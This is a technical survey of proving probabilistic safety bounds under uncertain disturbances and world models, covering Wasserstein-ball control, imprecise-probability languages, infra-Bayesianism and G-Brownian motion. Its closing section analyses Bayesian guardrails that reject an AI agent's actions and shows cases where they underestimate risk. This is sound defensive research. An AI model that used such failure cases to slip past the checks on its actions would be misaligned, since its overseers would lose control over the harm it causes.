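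The bound is easier to compute when the distribution can change at each step, because each step then needs only the values from the next one. A fixed distribution links all the steps, and Chen and colleagues describe the resulting problem as intractable. They accept the more pessimistic bound that comes from letting the distribution change. This bound also holds when gusts depend on one another, provided that the distribution of each gust, given everything before it, stays inside the ball, whereas a controller designed for independent gusts has no such guarantee.

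The computation for even this version grows exponentially with the dimensions of the state and the noise. The method also checks possible disturbances on an adaptive grid, so a strict proof would have to bound what happens between grid points. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the computation by starting with a backup controller already known to be safe. Their filter only has to decide when to switch to that controller, which it does by comparing the failure rate in samples with a threshold adjusted for the Wasserstein radius. They applied the filter to a simple vehicle model, a racing car and a fighter jet.

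### Heating a room with too few samples

In the first test by Chen and colleagues, a heater that is either on or off must bring a room from about 23.7 °C to between 24.4 and 24.6 °C within twelve steps, without leaving the range from 23 to 26 °C. The required probability of success is 0.9. The true disturbance is uniform between −0.12 and 0.12 °C, but the controllers are given only its range and a few samples. An ordinary controller treats the samples as the true distribution, while the robust one uses a ball of order 1.

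Each row of the table summarises 100 runs. A run succeeds if the true probability of completing the task is above 0.9 from every starting temperature tested. The third column gives the average Wasserstein distance between the samples and the true distribution. It follows from the uniform distribution and is not from the paper.

| Samples | Radius | Average distance to the truth | Successes, ordinary | Successes, robust |
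|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.080 | 54 | 99 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.034 | 66 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 68 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 74 | 100 |
| 40 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 86 | 100 |

The robust controller does much better than the ordinary one, especially with few samples. In three of ten runs that the paper reports in detail, five samples averaged about 0.04 degrees too warm by chance, and the ordinary controller's chance of success fell to between 0.35 and 0.56.

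But the theorem explains few of the successes in the last two rows, because the true distribution usually lies outside the ball. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee depends on the ball being correct. A bound can still hold when the true distribution is outside the ball, if the ball contains a distribution at least as dangerous for the same controller. That probably happened here, but showing it would need a separate argument.

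The heating rule also weakens the guarantee. To save energy, both controllers leave the heater off whenever the calculated probability of success, assuming the best choices afterwards, is still at least 0.9. This rule can let the probability fall by a tenth at one step and by a tenth of what remains at the next, leaving 0.81. The test is therefore only weak evidence for the proved figure, although it is good evidence that robustness helps when data are scarce.

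### A certificate for every distribution in the ball

For larger systems, Chen and colleagues replace value iteration with a distributionally robust barrier certificate. In its simplest form, this is a function f of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. From any safe state, its expected value after one step may grow by at most c, under every distribution in the ball. Then

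P(harm within T steps) ≤ f(x₀) + cT.

The argument resembles Platzer's proof rule, except that the gambler's expected winnings may now grow by a small amount c at each step. The bound eventually exceeds 1 unless c is zero, so it suits missions of limited length. For noise of unknown distribution, *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) covers limited time, and *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) covers unlimited time.

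Chen and colleagues use the dual form to find a certificate, letting the multiplier λ depend on the state. If the equations are polynomial, a solver can search for the certificate, the controller and λ together. For each required inequality, the solver tries to write the expression that must be nonnegative as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. A proof checker can confirm an exact solution by multiplying out the squares.

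Their second test has one dimension:

x′ = x + 0.1x² + u + w.

The state starts between −0.5 and 0 and must stay at or above −2 for 40 steps with a probability of at least 0.9. The input u ranges from 0 to 2. The disturbance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, truncated at −4 and 1, and the solver is given five samples of it. The certificate starts at no more than 0.04 and may grow by up to 0.0015 per step, so the probability of the state falling below −2 is at most 0.04 + 40 × 0.0015 = 0.10. In 10,000 simulations, the controller designed with a radius of 0.1 stayed safe 99.3% of the time, and the one designed with a radius of 0.01 stayed safe 91.8% of the time.

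Both figures are above 90%, but neither ball can contain the true distribution, because five points cannot represent a smooth curve closely enough. In the order-2 distance that defines the balls, the bell curve is at least 0.14 from any five-point distribution, wherever in the range its centre lies. The theorem therefore does not apply to the noise in the simulations.

The certificates printed in the paper's appendix also have a problem. Just below x = −2, where f must be at least 1, the two functions give about 0.63 and 0.66. Either the paper misprints the functions or they don't prove the stated bound, and a proof checker would have caught the error.

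The third test has four dimensions and 100 steps. The state starts within 0.3 of the origin and must stay within 1 of it with a probability of at least 0.92. The bound on the probability of harm is 0.04 + 100 × 0.0004 = 0.08, again from five samples and a radius of 0.1. In 10,000 simulations, 98.13% stayed safe. The test shows that the method can handle four dimensions, but it is a fairly mild test of safety because the controller can push with a force of up to 1 against a disturbance of at most 0.8.

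### One budget for the whole grid

A Wasserstein ball can also be combined with a grid of regions. Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty*, study systems that switch among a finite set of modes, such as a vehicle with eight possible headings. They build an interval model as if the distribution of the recorded noise were the true one, then let an adversary move probability between regions. They limit the total probability moved, weighted according to the shortest distance between the regions.

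The single limit makes the bounds much tighter. In the vehicle test, with 1,600 regions, ten samples and a radius of 0.005, the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success differed by 0.05 on average. When Gracia and colleagues converted the same ball into a separate interval for each region, the average gap was 0.83. Each interval has to allow for the most probability that could reach its region, so the adversary can in effect use the full limit many times. The tighter bounds took 76 seconds to compute with a method based on duality, compared with about 4 seconds for the intervals. A standard linear-programming solver needed ten hours for the same result.

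The gap grew to 0.18 at a radius of 0.01 and to 0.33 at 0.015, so the choice of radius matters greatly. Gracia and colleagues call the radius a tuning parameter in their tests with sampled noise, and therefore state no confidence level for those tests. The radius has a clearer meaning in another test, where the usual noise is a known bell curve. There, a radius of 0.0127 covers, among other changes, bell curves with up to about 1.7 times the variance.

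A later method by some of the same researchers doesn't use the ball. *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute an interval for each region, as Badings and colleagues did for their upper limits. This works badly on its own. In a hard vehicle task with 59,320 regions, the margin is still about 0.0015 per region with ten million samples. The margins add up to far more than 1, so an adversary can send nearly all the probability to regions from which the vehicle never succeeds, and the average gap was 0.87.

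They therefore add intervals for clusters of neighbouring regions and a limit on how far the noise is likely to reach, which cut the gap to 0.17. The next table compares this method with an earlier one from *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2024), which used a Wasserstein ball with a proper confidence level.

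| Task | Samples, ball | Gap, ball | Samples, clusters | Gap, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum in wind | 1,000,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 0.003 |
| Vehicle, two dimensions | 10,000,000 | 0.030 | 100,000 | 0.003 |
| Vehicle, three dimensions | 500,000,000 | 0.447 | 1,000,000 | 0.156 |
| System with multiplicative noise | 466,000 | 0.323 | 472,200 | 0.258 |

The ball's one statistical advantage is that it involves a single claim about the noise, so the engineer doesn't have to divide the error budget among intervals. The table suggests that this advantage doesn't make up for the extra samples the ball requires, at least for these tasks.

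### Who chooses the radius

A developer who chooses the radius can make many certificates pass by shrinking it, because at radius zero the proof assumes that the true distribution matches the samples exactly. The radius therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on whether the proof succeeds. Physics sometimes provides one. If an instrument misreads every gust by at most 0.1 m/s, a ball of radius 0.1 covers that error, though not the error from having few samples. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) similarly divides the radius into a part for the vehicle, which comes from the properties of its adaptive controller and needs no samples, and a part for its surroundings, which comes from data.

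For the error from sampling, the ball method of Gracia and colleagues uses a formula. With confidence 1 − β, the true distribution lies within a radius of

ε = g^(1/s) + φ√d (2 ln(1/β) / N)^(1/(2s)),

where s is the order, d is the number of noise dimensions, φ is the width of the range that the noise never leaves, and g is a bound on the average transport cost between the samples and the truth. Take one-dimensional noise with a range of width 1. To get the second term down to 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 60,000 samples with order 1 and 600 million with order 2. The smaller chance of harm that order 2 allowed for the same radius is therefore expensive.

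β also adds to the proved risk, as it does for any confidence set. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Control for Interacting Agents under Logical Constraints*, Bahari Kordabad, Vlahakis and colleagues (2025) specify the two separately. They plan for a vehicle moving among others that it doesn't control, and set both the probability with which it must meet its constraints and the confidence that the data support this. They assign the other vehicles ranges of possible behaviour, without probabilities.

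The problem gets much worse in higher dimensions, and a better formula can't fully remove it. If the noise is uniform on a cube with sides of length 1, most of the cube has to be close to some sample. Even with perfectly spaced samples, and with distance measured along the largest component, a radius of 0.01 requires about 53,000 samples in three dimensions, 6 billion in six, and 10²⁰ for noise in all twelve dimensions of a full drone model. A smaller ball might still give a correct bound for a particular controller, as in the heated room, but then the proof can't rely on the ball containing the true distribution.

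Bounding very small probabilities takes a lot of data even in one dimension. If all samples lie 0.5 from the unsafe region, a bound of one in a million needs an order-1 radius of 0.0000005. For uniform noise with a range of width 1, the average distance between the empirical and true distributions falls to that radius only after about 400 billion records. Counting failures takes only about three million trials, as for the autonomous car. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a ball covers every controller the engineer might design later, while the trials test only one. But for a single finished controller and a rare harm, counting needs far less data.

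The hardest case is a rare event that is far from all the data. Suppose one gust in a thousand is 20 m/s stronger than the rest, which lie within a range of 1 m/s. A record of 1,000 gusts has a 37% chance of containing no strong gust. An engineer who sees such a record and sets φ to 1 gets a radius of at least 0.08 at 95% confidence, but the resulting bound may be false because no distribution in the ball gives the strong gust any probability. Setting φ to 21 gives a radius of at least 1.6, and the bound on the probability of entering an unsafe region half a metre per second away is then 1, which is useless. The engineer cannot determine from the data which φ is right.

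The cluster method of Gracia and colleagues is more practical because it can estimate the range from data. If N samples all stay within some limit, there is high confidence that only a small probability lies beyond it. They set this probability to 0.001 and let the adversary treat all of it as harmful. At their stated confidence of one minus a billionth, this requires about 21,400 samples. Two of their pendulum tests used only 5,000 and 10,000 samples, which by the same formula support confidence of about 99.3% and 99.995%.

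The allowance accumulates with each step, as a world model's error does, so the chance of harm from it alone could reach 63% over 1,000 steps. Reducing it to one in a million per step at the same confidence would take about 21 million samples.

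## Languages and calculi for sets of probabilities

A drone's flight can depend on a mass that nobody has weighed, gusts that vary at random and another pilot whose decisions follow no known distribution. A logic that covers all of these has to carry sets of probabilities through a whole program, where later steps use the results of earlier ones. The basic tool is the lower expectation, which the statistician Peter Walley put at the centre of a 1991 book on imprecise probability. For a credal set C and a quantity f, it is the smallest average that any distribution in the set gives:

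E̲[f] = min E_P[f], with P ranging over C.

The upper expectation Ē[f] is the largest average value of f under any distribution in the set, and the lower expectation is the smallest. If f is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, these are the event's upper and lower probabilities.

Lower expectations obey three rules:

- E̲[f] is never below the smallest possible value of f.
- Multiplying f by a non-negative number multiplies E̲[f] by the same number.
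- E̲[f + g] is at least E̲[f] + E̲[g].

Conversely, any way of assigning values that obeys all three rules is the lower expectation of some credal set. The third rule is called superadditivity. Ordinary expectations satisfy it with equality, but lower expectations often don't. Suppose two robots each try to make one delivery a night through separate corridors. A cleaner blocks exactly one corridor each night, but nobody knows how often each is blocked. The guaranteed average for each robot is 0 deliveries, because the cleaner may always block its corridor, but the guaranteed average for both together is 1. The individual averages add up to less because they come from different distributions, which can't both be true.

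Upper expectations are subadditive for the same reason, meaning that the upper expectation of a sum is at most the sum of the upper expectations. A proof that adds upper bounds on harm is therefore still correct, though the total may be too high.

### A fair coin and an unknown choice

Suppose two drones are flying straight at each other. One flips a fair coin to decide whether to swerve east or west. The other drone's pilot also picks a side, in some unknown way, and the drones collide if the sides match. If the pilot picks without seeing the coin, the probability of a collision is exactly 1/2, because a fair coin matches either side half the time. If the pilot can see the coin first, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

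The largest probability in the first case is 1/2, found by averaging over the coin for each k and then taking the maximum. In the second case it is 1, found by taking the maximum over k for each result of the coin and then averaging. So the order of the coin flip and the choice of k matters even if neither uses the other's result, whereas swapping two such steps in an ordinary probabilistic program changes nothing.

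This makes it hard to build large programs out of small ones. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, start from three laws that programmers usually take for granted:

- Two steps can swap places if neither uses the other's result.
- A step can be dropped if nothing later uses its result.
- If both branches of an if-statement begin with the same step, that step can move in front of the if-statement.

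They show with an example of three colours that no language with unnamed unknown choices can keep all of these laws and still tell apart programs with different credal sets. The same derivation works for the drones:

1. The pilot picks k, the coin lands, and the program checks for a match. The probability of a collision is 1/2.
2. Swap the steps, so that the coin lands first.
3. Move the pilot's choice into the branches. After "east", the pilot picks k and the drones collide if k is east. After "west", the pilot picks k and they collide if k is west.
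4. Rename the second k as k′, since the name of a local variable shouldn't matter.
5. Add an unused choice of k′ to the first branch and an unused choice of k to the second, then move both choices in front of the coin flip.

The final program picks both k and k′ in advance, then uses k after "east" and k′ after "west". If k is east and k′ is west, the drones always collide. The probability of a collision can now be anything from 0 to 1, although each rewriting step seemed harmless.

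If one also assumes that the order in which someone lists the options is irrelevant, the result is even stranger. Write t ⊕ u for an unknown choice between programs t and u, and t + u for a fair coin flip between them. Then

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u) = (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t) = (t + u) ⊕ (u + t) = t + u.

The first and last steps use the law that a choice between two identical programs changes nothing, and the third swaps the coin flip with the unknown choice. These laws would therefore make an unknown choice equivalent to a fair coin, which is the confusion that sets of probabilities are meant to prevent. Earlier languages avoided this by dropping one law or another. The leading approach, which computes a convex set of distributions at each step, drops the law that allows steps to be swapped.

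### Naming the unknown choices

The derivation goes wrong at step 4 because the notation doesn't show whether the two branches share one unknown choice or have separate ones. Liell-Cock and Staton therefore give every unknown choice a name. Choices always have the same result if they share a name and are unrelated otherwise. A program then stands for a function that takes a yes-or-no value for each name and returns one ordinary distribution, instead of directly standing for a set of distributions. The credal set consists of the distributions this function returns and all their weighted averages.

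With two names, the drones have four cases:

| Pilot's side if the coin says east | Pilot's side if the coin says west | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| East | East | 1/2 |
| East | West | 1 |
| West | East | 0 |
| West | West | 1/2 |

With one name, only the first and last rows remain, so the probability is exactly 1/2. A modeller uses one name if the pilot cannot see the coin and two if the pilot can. All three laws now hold, as long as separate parts of a program use different names.

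Liell-Cock and Staton prove that composing programs with names never gives a larger credal set than composing convex sets step by step, and sometimes gives a smaller one. For the ten-step flight with a drone of unknown mass, giving the mass a single name lowers the bound on the chance of failure from 0.263 to 0.183.

The other theorem is that treating any more programs as equal would either break one of the laws or equate programs with different credal sets. A drawback is that programs with the same credal set can still count as different. For example, a program that reports k and one that reports the opposite of k both allow every probability from 0 to 1, but they behave differently inside a larger program that also uses k.

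Names can also give a bound that is too low if the modeller uses them carelessly. Take the coin from the first section, with a fixed but unknown probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the modeller uses one name to select either 0.4 or 0.6 and then tosses the coin twice. The two tosses differ with probability 0.48 in both cases, so the language gives exactly 0.48. But if the true probability of heads is 0.5, the tosses differ with probability 0.5. Averaging the two extreme cases doesn't produce this case, because the probability that the tosses differ depends on the square of the unknown probability. Using a separate name for each toss gives a safe upper bound of 0.52.

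The theory covers only programs with finitely many outcomes and no loops. Each unknown choice happens once, so a program cannot learn about an unknown quantity by sampling it repeatedly. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) presents a simpler diagrammatic language that keeps the swapping and dropping laws but has no construct for renaming choices.

### A working language and its bounds

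*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) implements the idea as a language called IMP, a library of about 1,200 lines for the programming language Haskell. The compiler tracks the names in each program and rejects any attempt to join two programs that share a name, which prevents programmers from linking two unknowns by accident. IMP then translates the program into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of the yes-or-no decisions that lead to each outcome. In this graph, an ordinary coin flip has a fixed weight and an unknown choice has a free weight.

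When the other weights stay fixed, the probability of an outcome changes linearly with each free weight, so the extremes occur where every free weight is 0 or 1. IMP finds exact bounds by trying all these combinations. For a robot that needs two successful moves, each with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, it tries four combinations and finds that the probability of success is between 0.36 and 0.81. Sometimes an unknown doesn't affect the result. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that hides a goat. IMP calculates that switching doors wins with probability exactly 2/3, however the host chooses when two doors are available to open.

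The number of combinations doubles with each name, so a robot with a different unknown at each of 30 steps has about a billion combinations to consider. No method can avoid this in general, because computing exact bounds is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Robust value iteration is fast because it assumes that nature chooses again in every state, and names are meant to remove that assumption.

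IMP offers two shortcuts. Interval arithmetic needs only one pass through the graph and always gives safe bounds, but it doesn't track which unknowns are linked, so the bounds can be too wide. In one example, it gives a range from −5 to 5 when the exact expected score is 0. The other shortcut searches for the worst case by repeatedly adjusting the free weights. This shows how bad one case is, but doesn't prove that no other case is worse.

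The paper's example gives reason to be cautious about this search. A robot crosses a road in two moves and scores 10 for reaching the far side, −10 for stopping in the middle and 0 for ending where it started. Each move goes forward with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. If it doesn't, the robot goes backward with a probability between 0 and 0.2 and otherwise stays put. Liell-Cock and Staton report that the search found a lowest expected score of 4.5. But the printed program's expected score is at most about 3.5, and its minimum is −2.5, when both moves go forward with probability 0.5 and neither goes backward. Either the printed program differs from the one they ran or the search gave a wrong answer. Trying all sixteen combinations of extreme probabilities would have settled the question.

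Another recent language, noDice, has unknown choices without names and uses faster algorithms, but swapping independent steps can then change a program's meaning.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the theory of AI alignment, use sets of distributions in infra-Bayesianism, a framework for agents that learn and decide in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all false can still become confident in one of them. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the framework as a solution to this problem. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave things out and still be true. For example, it might give exact probabilities for how a robot's arm moves but only a set of distributions for what people nearby do. The agent picks the policy with the highest lower expectation.

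Learning is harder than deciding, because applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set can make an agent contradict its own plans. Suppose a gambler can bet £1 on a fair coin and receives £2.20 if it lands heads. The bet returns £1.10 on average, which is better than keeping the £1. Before the coin is revealed, a referee announces whether it matches an unknown choice k and offers to cancel the bet and return the £1. If the announcement is "match", the coin shows heads exactly if k is heads. The lower expectation of the bet is now 0, so the gambler cancels. The same happens if the announcement is "no match", so the gambler makes a bet that they are certain to cancel.

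Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by remembering the branches that didn't happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the definitions in a simple form. An a-measure is a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, both non-negative. It gives a payoff f the value

λE_μ[f] + b.

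An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and its lower expectation is the smallest value any of them gives. A credal set is the special case where every λ is 1 and every b is 0. After an observation, the agent removes the ruled-out branches from μ and adds to b the payoff it would have expected from them. It then rescales all the values in the same way, which doesn't change the ranking of its options.

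The table shows the gambler's options after "match", before rescaling. The offset is what the bet would have contributed after "no match", which is nothing if k is heads and half of £2.20 if k is tails.

| Method | Option | Value if k is heads | Value if k is tails | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule for each k | Keep the bet | £2.20 | £0 | £0 |
| Bayes' rule for each k | Cancel | £1 | £1 | £1 |
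| Infra-Bayesian | Keep the bet | £1.10 + £0 | £0 + £1.10 | £1.10 |
| Infra-Bayesian | Cancel | £0.50 + £0 | £0.50 + £1.10 | £0.50 |

The infra-Bayesian gambler keeps the bet, as planned. But the updated values depend on what the agent would have done after a different observation, so checking them requires knowing the whole policy. This matters more for a monitor that recalculates the risk during a flight than for a safety proof that covers the whole flight in advance.

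Aryal and colleagues also built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It did better in the worst case than a Bayesian agent in a test with Knightian uncertainty, but so far it handles only problems with a few outcomes and no changing state.

### What such an agent can learn

The main theoretical results concern regret, which is how much less a learner earns than it could have with better knowledge. In a robust bandit problem, the learner chooses an action in each of T rounds. The true hypothesis assigns a credal set to each action. An adversary picks any distribution from that set, and the outcome is drawn from that distribution. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The regret is T × V minus the learner's expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's expected average reward falls short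 of V by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as T grows.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved an upper bound on regret proportional to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a large class of problems in which linear equations define the credal sets. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear. It also proved a √T bound for learning robust Markov decision processes over many episodes, where the best previous bound grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. The paper's algorithm is too inefficient to run on large problems.

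*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret for the case where the set of actions and the set of outcomes are both balls. The learner keeps an estimate of which average outcomes each action allows. It repeats one promising action until the observed average differs enough from this estimate, then enlarges the estimate and chooses again. It needs only about log T enlargements. Kosoy and Pathak's own version had T^(2/3) regret, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T, the best possible rate.

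Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. Finding the best action is then hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. This is discouraging because a simplex is the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best action is easy but learning is hard.

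A regret bound is weaker than a safety guarantee. If each crash reduces reward by one unit, regret of √T allows about 1,000 extra crashes in a million rounds, and most of them could happen early. The results show that agents can learn from incomplete hypotheses, but an agent that must never crash needs a proved safety bound before it starts.

### Noise of uncertain strength

Neither framework deals with the continuous noise in SdL's differential equations. In 2006, Shige Peng introduced a theory that does, G-Brownian motion. *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty* (2010) traces the theory's motivation to finance, where traders have to price options without knowing how volatile a share will be. In one dimension, the volatility σ may take any value between σ₁ and σ₂ at any moment, and it can depend on the entire past but not on future noise.

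Let u(t, x) be the upper expectation of a quantity f after time t, when the motion starts at x. It satisfies

∂u/∂t = ½ max σ² ∂²u/∂x², with σ ranging from σ₁ to σ₂.

The worst case uses σ₂ where u curves upwards, because extra noise raises the average there, and σ₁ where u curves downwards. If σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, the equation becomes the ordinary heat equation, and *G-Brownian Motion and Dynamic Risk Measure under Volatility Uncertainty* (2007) notes that the process is then ordinary Brownian motion.

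Letting σ vary can produce a higher risk than any constant value. Suppose a drone hovers exactly above the end of a sheltering wall, the sheltered side is off limits, and the gust strength σ is 0.1 on that side and 0.2 on the exposed side. With any constant σ, the probability that the drone is on the sheltered side after a minute would be 1/2. With these two strengths it is 2/3, because the drone moves more slowly in the shelter and so takes longer to leave. An engineer who checked every constant strength from 0.1 to 0.2 would therefore underestimate the risk.

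The possible distributions are also mutually singular, meaning that each gives probability 1 to a set of paths to which the others give probability 0. This is because the volatility of a Brownian motion can be calculated exactly from a continuous record of its path, by summing its squared small movements. So no single distribution can serve as a reference for the rest, and a Kullback–Leibler ball around one Brownian motion contains none with a different volatility. *Financial markets with volatility uncertainty* (2010) therefore describes the upper expectation without starting from a probability measure.

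Much of the ordinary calculus still works. *Multi-Dimensional G-Brownian Motion and Related Stochastic Calculus under G-Expectation* proves that stochastic differential equations with this noise have unique solutions, and there is a version of Itô's formula. Platzer's rule for differential equations should therefore carry over. For an equation with drift b and a danger function f, the condition that the expected danger never increases becomes

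b f′ + ½σ² f″ ≤ 0 for every σ from σ₁ to σ₂.

The left-hand side is linear in σ², so checking σ₁ and σ₂ is enough. This would let SdL prove the robust bounds that currently need an argument outside the logic. It would still not cover sudden jumps, and gusts that persist in one direction would also need an uncertain drift.

### What an imprecise version of SdL would need

A logic that combined these ideas would first need a semantics that gives every program a precise meaning. SdL's programs have continuous states, loops and differential equations. Named choices cover none of these yet, and G-Brownian motion covers only the differential equations. The semantics would also have to distinguish fixed unknowns, such as a mass, from changing ones, such as wind strength, and exclude ways of choosing that are so irregular that the resulting probabilities don't exist.

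The proof rules are probably the easier part, because the simplest ones are safe. Write Ē_α[f] for the upper expectation of f after running program α. Then

Ē[f] after a random choice ≤ λĒ_α[f] + νĒ_β[f]

Ē[f] after running α, then β ≤ Ē_α[Ē_β[f]]

where the random choice runs α with probability λ and β with probability ν. Both hold whether or not α and β share unknown choices. For the two drones they give a collision bound of 1, which is correct but useless if the pilot cannot see the coin. To get 1/2, the logic also needs a rule that fixes k first and proves the bound separately for each value. For a loop, it would be enough to find a non-negative danger function whose upper expectation never rises during one pass.

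The missing instruction that draws a value from a set of distributions would sometimes have a simple proof rule. If a gust w has mean zero and variance v, the average of (x + w)² is x² + v, whatever the shape of the distribution. Suppose gusts push the hovering drone once a second, each with mean zero and variance 0.01/60 regardless of what came before. The danger function from the earlier section then gives the same bound of 0.010 on the probability of straying a metre within a minute, for all such gusts.

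Software is the largest gap. IMP handles only discrete programs, and Liell-Cock and Staton describe continuous distributions as a further challenge. SdL had no implementation as of late 2024. ARIA helped fund both papers on named choices and the regret results of Appel and Kosoy and of Kosoy and Pathak, but none of this work covers differential equations. ARIA wants its theory teams to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models and specifications. It also lists projects on a unified semantics at the University of Manchester and on types for analysing probabilistic programs at the University of Kent.

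## Bounding harm with a probability distribution over world models

Many Bayesians see no need for sets of probabilities. They treat the question of which world model is right as one more uncertain fact, so they can give each model a probability and average over them. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows this. They argue that learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations, and that inferring a whole distribution over models from data would in theory solve the problem.

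The calculation starts with a prior, which is a probability P(τ) for each model τ before the data D arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) P(D | τ′).

This is the posterior. The predictive probability of harm is the average over all models, weighted by the posterior:

P(harm | D) = Σ P(τ | D) P(harm | τ).

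*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that averaging over world models is safer than picking the one that fits best. If two models explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will cause harm, ordinary training may produce the one that predicts no harm, while an average over both still assigns the harm some probability.

### One error, many runs

Suppose the posterior gives 90% probability to a low-risk model, in which each run causes harm with probability 0.001, and 10% to a high-risk model, in which that probability is 0.05. The average probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, and the worst case is 0.05. The system would therefore meet a limit of 0.01 per run if the limit applied to the average, but not if it applied to the worst case.

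The table shows what happens over 100 runs.

| Calculation | At least one harm | Five or more harms |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk model | 0.095 | Below 0.0000001 |
| High-risk model | 0.994 | 0.56 |
| Average of the two models, weighted 90 to 10 | 0.19 | 0.056 |
| Independent runs at the average rate of 0.0059 | 0.45 | 0.0003 |

The last row is wrong because it treats the correct model as chosen afresh for each run. The expected number of harms is 0.59 either way, but when the correct model is the same on every run, the harms are concentrated in the cases where the high-risk model is true. Assuming independence more than doubles the calculated chance of any harm, understates the chance of five or more harms by a factor of over 150, and hides that harm is almost certain under the high-risk model.

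Copies of a system share the error too. If the runs happen one after another and the first causes harm, the probability of the high-risk model rises from 10% to 85%, and the predicted risk of the next run rises from 0.0059 to 0.043. The company can then stop. If a hundred copies run at the same time, the company learns nothing until they finish, and under the high-risk model about five of them will have caused harm.

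The (1 − ε)ⁿ rule of Dalrymple and colleagues assumes that the world model has a new chance of error at each step. If the model is instead either right throughout or wrong throughout, its chance of error counts only once, but an error affects every step.

### The most cautious plausible model

A guardrail is a check that rejects an AI system's proposed action if the estimated chance of harm is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how a guardrail can bound the true chance of harm without knowing the true model. The paper illustrates the problem with a committee of equally wise people who hold different theories of the world, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority may overrule that member. The most pessimistic member's estimate is never too low, but a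 large enough committee will always include someone who predicts disaster. The guardrail therefore has to ignore theories that the data have made implausible.

Formally, there is a countable list of theories. Each assigns probabilities to observations and to harm, given the situation x and the proposed action. One theory on the list, τ*, generates the data, and its prior probability is above zero.

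For independent data, the guardrail picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ) and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations this estimate is never below the true one. With enough data, τ* almost surely has the highest posterior of all. Writing f(τ) for the probability of harm under τ,

P(τ* | D) f(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) f(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) f(τ*),

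and dividing by P(τ* | D) gives f(τ̃) ≥ f(τ*).

The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. In the two-model example, the products are 0.0009 and 0.005, so the estimate starts at 0.05. After 35 safe runs it drops to 0.001, even though the high-risk model still has a probability of almost 2%. If that model is true, 35 safe runs in a row happen about one time in six, and the guardrail then underestimates the risk by a factor of 50.

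A second theorem doesn't assume independence, and its bound holds at all times simultaneously. It uses the gambling argument behind Platzer's proof rule. If τ* is true, the inverse of its posterior never rises on average, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true theory, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest that any kept theory assigns.

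With δ = 5% and a 10% prior on the high-risk model, α has to be just below 0.005. The guardrail now drops the high-risk model only after 62 safe runs. If that model is true, the chance of 62 safe runs in a row is 4.2%, which is within the permitted 5%. Because 1 − δ is a confidence level, δ adds to the overall risk, just as β did for estimated parameters.

The theorem depends on the prior only through the weight it gives the true theory. Since nobody knows which theory is true, α has to be small enough for the least probable theory that might be true. Suppose the prior halves with every bit needed to write a theory down, and the true theory takes 100 bits. Then α has to be about 4 in 10³², but even an α this small can sometimes work. If the low-risk model is true and the high-risk one starts with the same prior, about 1,400 safe runs are enough to drop the high-risk model, because the evidence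 against it grows exponentially. However, a theory that matches the truth on everything observed so far but predicts disaster from a new action may stay on the list until someone tries that action.

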